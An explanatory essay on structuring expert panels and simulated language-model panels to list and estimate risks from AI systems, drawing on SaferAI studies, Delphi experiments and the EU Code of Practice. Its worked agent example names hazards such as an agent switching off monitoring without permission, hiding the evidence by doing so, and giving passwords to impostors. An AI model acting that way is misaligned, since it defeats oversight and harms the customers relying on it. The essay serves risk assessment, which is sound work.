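An organiser can run an open search for hazards first and a structured estimate afterwards. Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that manages small companies' computer systems by installing updates, creating accounts and handling staff requests. The developer recruits three AI researchers, three security specialists, three network administrators, a fraud investigator, an insurer and an office manager. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for their ransomware estimates and 9 accepted. At that rate, recruiting twelve could take nearly 60 invitations.

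The hours and counts below are illustrative.

| Step | Hours per expert | Result | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts list hazards privately | 1 | 180 entries, 15 from each expert | Experiments on brainstorming |
| 2. Organisers merge duplicates and delete nothing else | 0 | 70 hazards, 40 of them from only one expert | Reasoning |
| 3. Three mixed groups of four discuss the list | 2 | 15 more hazards, for a total of 85 | Mostly reasoning |
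| 4. Experts privately score every hazard, and 12 go forward | 0.5 | 1,020 quick scores | Reasoning, and the example of the conservation scan |
| 5. Organisers rewrite the 12 hazards as questions | 0 | 24 questions | Many recorded misreadings |
| 6. Experts estimate privately | 2 | 1,008 numbers | Experiments on group estimates |
| 7. The same groups see everyone's answers and discuss them | 1.5 | Reasons and corrections | Experiments, with mixed results |
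| 8. Experts revise privately | 1 | Up to 1,008 revised numbers | The reef study and others like it |
| 9. Organisers reopen the list and record dissents | 0.5 | Late hazards and written objections | Reasoning |

The full sequence takes each expert 8.5 hours, or 102 hours for the panel. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and most of the experiments supporting individual steps used students or factual questions.

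When merging the lists, organisers should combine entries only if the cause and the harm are the same. For example, "the agent gives a password to a caller who claims to be the boss" should stay separate from the similar entry "the agent leaks passwords", because it describes how the leak happens and so is much more useful to a tester.

The groups can start with the hazards that only one person named. Each group's members will have named about 13 of these 40 hazards, and discussing each for three minutes leaves 80 minutes for anything else they want to raise.

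The organisers need to turn a hazard such as "the agent gets round security monitoring" into a question that experts can answer. They might ask, "If 10,000 companies use the agent, will the developer or a customer publicly confirm by the end of 2027 that it switched off a monitoring tool without permission?" This question is narrower than the hazard, because a company may never notice or may keep quiet. The organisers would also ask what the worst such case would cost. In the IDEA format, each expert gives three numbers for a probability and four for a cost, which makes 84 numbers for 12 hazards.

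After the revisions, the organisers average the answers with equal weights, unless they have good seed questions. They also publish each group's average, so readers can see any gap between the groups.

They reopen the list at the end because estimating can bring new hazards to mind. An expert working out the cost of the worst case may realise that one faulty update would reach every customer on the same night. It is too late to estimate this hazard, but they can add it to the list, marked "not estimated". Another expert may object that an agent that switches off monitoring also destroys the evidence, so the panel's low probability reflects how likely people are to detect such an incident rather than how likely it is to happen. Anyone who reads the average should also read that objection.

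### Many hazards briefly, or a few in depth?

Each expert has two hours for the first estimates, and the organiser has to decide how to spend them.

| Plan | Hazards estimated | Time per hazard | Hazards without an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85 | 85 seconds | 0 |
| A shortlist | 12 | 10 minutes | 73 |
| A few in depth | 3 | 40 minutes | 82 |

Nobody can give seven careful numbers in 85 seconds, so the first plan would produce little more than a ranking. Ten minutes is slightly more than SaferAI's malware workshop allowed for a single probability. Even 40 minutes is short compared with the time needed for SaferAI's ransomware study, which asked each expert for 200 numbers per round about one type of attack (four numbers for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says this kind of risk model can take experts up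 to a month of part-time work.

More detail doesn't always improve an estimate, either. According to the same paper, splitting a risk into small steps can leave out routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgment.

The organiser could also divide the list among groups of four, with each group estimating about 28 hazards at four minutes per hazard. That would cover the whole list, but nobody could compare the groups' answers, and each average would come from four people.

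I would choose the shortlist for a first exercise, because the quick scores already give a rough ranking of everything else.

### Who should choose the shortlist?

The developer shouldn't choose the 12 hazards alone, because it has a product to release. Ranking by the experts' average score isn't enough either, because a hazard that only one person understands will usually score low.

One solution is to give six places to the hazards with the highest scores and let each of the three groups add one that it thinks the others have undervalued. The organisers then draw the last three at random from the remaining 76. If the panel rates one of these as highly as the top six, the quick scores are missing important hazards. This check is weak. If a tenth of the 76 are serious, three draws have only about a 27% chance of including one. The developer can pay for more places but shouldn't be able to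 remove a hazard.

Hazards that are hard to quantify can be left out at this stage without anyone deciding they are unimportant. SaferAI's method for choosing which cyberattacks to model starts from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. In the published study, the team modelled nine, favouring attacks that had been common in the past. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges this bias and argues that new kinds of attack will probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. Favouring common attacks is reasonable for estimating a typical year's losses, but not for finding unprecedented harms. The paper also doesn't claim to cover diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption.

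In the agent exercise, an office manager might worry that staff will forget how to run their own systems. The organisers could cover part of this worry by asking what share of customers could restore their network within a day if the agent stopped working. If no question fits, they can describe the hazard in words, name someone to watch it and set a date to review it. The hazard should stay in the main table with a blank under "probability", because readers will assume that a hazard missing from the table doesn't exist.

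### What does the EU's code of practice ask for?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting describe the code in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. It concerns "systemic", or large-scale, risks, which would exclude one small company losing its files. It covers models and not the products built on them, but developers are supposed to consider the software a model is likely to become part of.

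Developers who sign the code agree to identify risks in these steps:

1. They list risks that could come from the model and be systemic, starting from types set out in an appendix. They take account of incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and relevant information from bodies such as the EU's AI Office and its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts.
2. They analyse the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic.
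3. They add four risks that the code specifies for every such model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
4. They write scenarios for each risk they have identified.

They then analyse each risk by gathering information, testing the model, modelling how harm could happen, estimating the risk and monitoring the model after release. They must complete the full process at least before putting a model on the market.

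The code calls the identification process "structured", meaning that the developer follows set steps. It doesn't require private lists, anonymous estimates or any other protocol for experts. It suggests expert interviews and panels, among other methods, for gathering information, but none is compulsory, so a developer could complete the identification steps without convening a panel. The introduction also recognises the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society and academia.

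The exercise with twelve experts would fit the code well. The open list could go beyond the types in the appendix, and the rewritten questions could be based on the required scenarios. The code covers structured forecasts more explicitly elsewhere. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and they may use probability distributions, surveys and combined forecasts to do so.

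### How does a simulated panel work?

A human panel is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give one model five instructions, each describing an imaginary expert, or persona. For cybersecurity, the personas are a defender with ten years' experience, a specialist in taking malware apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

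Each persona receives the same evidence and produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. Another copy of the model summarises the answers and the main arguments without attributing them to anyone. The personas then revise their answers, and the program combines the results. Repeating SaferAI's malware workshop this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

Lorenz and Fritz couldn't score estimates of real attacks, so they used three collections of hacking tasks on which other researchers had already tested many AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked the personas to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

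| Collection | Correlation with the real success rates | Average error, in percentage points | Error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

The estimates were also well calibrated on average: predicted and actual success rates typically differed by 1.6 to 4.1 points. The personas' ranges were less reliable and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the collection.

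These tests used a single round, so they didn't measure whether feedback and revision help. They were also fairly easy for a model with prior information about the agents. Someone who knows that one agent solved 20% of the tasks and a later version solved 60% can guess fairly well how a version released in between would do. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Estimating how many criminals will adopt a new tool is a different kind of problem, so these results may not apply to it.

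### How closely do simulated experts match real ones?

GPT-5.1's estimates on the malware workshop's questions differed from those of human Group A by 5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points.

The simulated panels did worse on quantities without an upper limit. In the ransomware study, experts estimated how many criminal groups would carry out a type of attack if they had highly capable AI, given a baseline of 10 groups without it. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with high warming, the human median was 120 mm, while both models gave about 65 mm.

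Murray and colleagues had found a similar pattern with five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when a risk model multiplies its factors. In the full ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

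The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, even though the question said it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made mistakes too. One ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate about a third as large, although AI was supposed to help the attackers.

For the eight SaferAI models that relied only on simulated experts, a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the figures for implausible values. In a separate test of whether such reviews work, the team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

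### Are five personas five experts?

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If everyone is equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is r, then n people are worth this many independent ones:

Independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Number asked | If r is 0.3 | If r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

If the errors of one model's personas have a correlation of 0.8, going from five personas to 50 achieves almost nothing.

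Nobody has measured r for these risk estimates, because the true answers are unknown, but the personas seem closely related. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the malware estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

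Using models from several developers should therefore help more than writing extra personas, although the models learned from much of the same text. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and the differences between models, because the final answers agree too closely.

Feedback can also pull a simulated expert away from a good answer. For one question in the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The team wanted the average among victims who pay, but the wording could also mean the average over all attacks, which is $165,000. Four of the five Claude personas started from the lower figure. The fifth started from the intended one and answered $575,000, but moved to $275,000 after learning that its answer was an outlier. The one GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its interpretation and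 pointed out that the others might be answering a different question.

With clearer wording, all the personas used the intended figure. Organisers could test their questions on simulated panels in this way before asking people. The test costs very little and would work even if the panels' estimates were wrong.

### Does agreement with experts show calibration?

A simulated panel that perfectly matches human experts also reproduces their mistakes. Before Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do. A model that had given exactly the same answers would have overestimated the novices by just as much, despite scoring perfectly for agreement with the forecasters.

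Agreement between models and experts is even harder to interpret when the experts disagree with each other. In the malware workshop, GPT-5.1's answers were close to Group A's, but nobody knows whether Group A or Group B was right. The models may also have been trained on the experts' writing, in which case their answers agree partly because they repeat it.

The hacking tasks are better evidence because they have known answers, but like seed questions, they may not predict performance on other kinds of question well. A more convincing test would ask simulated and human panels the same forecasting questions about AI incidents over the next year and score both once the outcomes are known.

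### Can models list hazards?

Models can also contribute to the open-ended part of an exercise. In 2023 Zana Buçinca and colleagues published AHA!, a system that gives people and a language model short scenarios in which an AI system misbehaves and asks who could be harmed and how. Together, people and the model described a more varied set of harms than either did alone.

In a newer and larger test, Fröhling and colleagues gave six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, different attitudes to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" and "enthusiastic". Each copy started from one use of AI and listed its immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and finally effects on society as a whole. The program kept the harmful effects and removed duplicates. The four uses tested were a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative and an app for arranging assisted dying.

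The final lists had 21 to 31 risks for each use, compared with 7 to 17 from human experts working without AI. The models' risks averaged 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5 for novelty, while the human risks mostly scored below 2.3. But the human risks were rated more likely and more severe, and different people rated the two sets.

The counts also overstate the models' performance. Three of the 21 risks for the companion chatbot are slightly different wordings of the same risk, that worsening mental health burdens health services. Many other items, such as "Societal inequalities deepen significantly", are so broad that they could apply to almost any technology. Running the program more than about 20 times added few new items, and the program identified no environmental risks.

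The 19 risks that human specialists added after seeing the models' lists were often more specific. One specialist asked what happens if a child tells the toy about being abused and nobody passes it on to the school or the police. A toy company can address this, for example by deciding in advance whom the toy should alert. Another foresaw a grey market in drugs growing up around the assisted-dying app.

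Fröhling and colleagues say both that their system can find risks nobody has categorised before and that models mostly rearrange what people have already anticipated. Their ratings can't show which is right, because a risk that is new to a rater may already be in the literature. GPT-4.1 mini is also far behind today's best models, which might do better.

In the agent exercise, the experts should see a model's list only after they have handed in their own. The groups can then use it to look for gaps, and the organisers can label each item with its source. If the model's items turn out to be mostly vague or repetitive, the organisers can give them less time in the next exercise.
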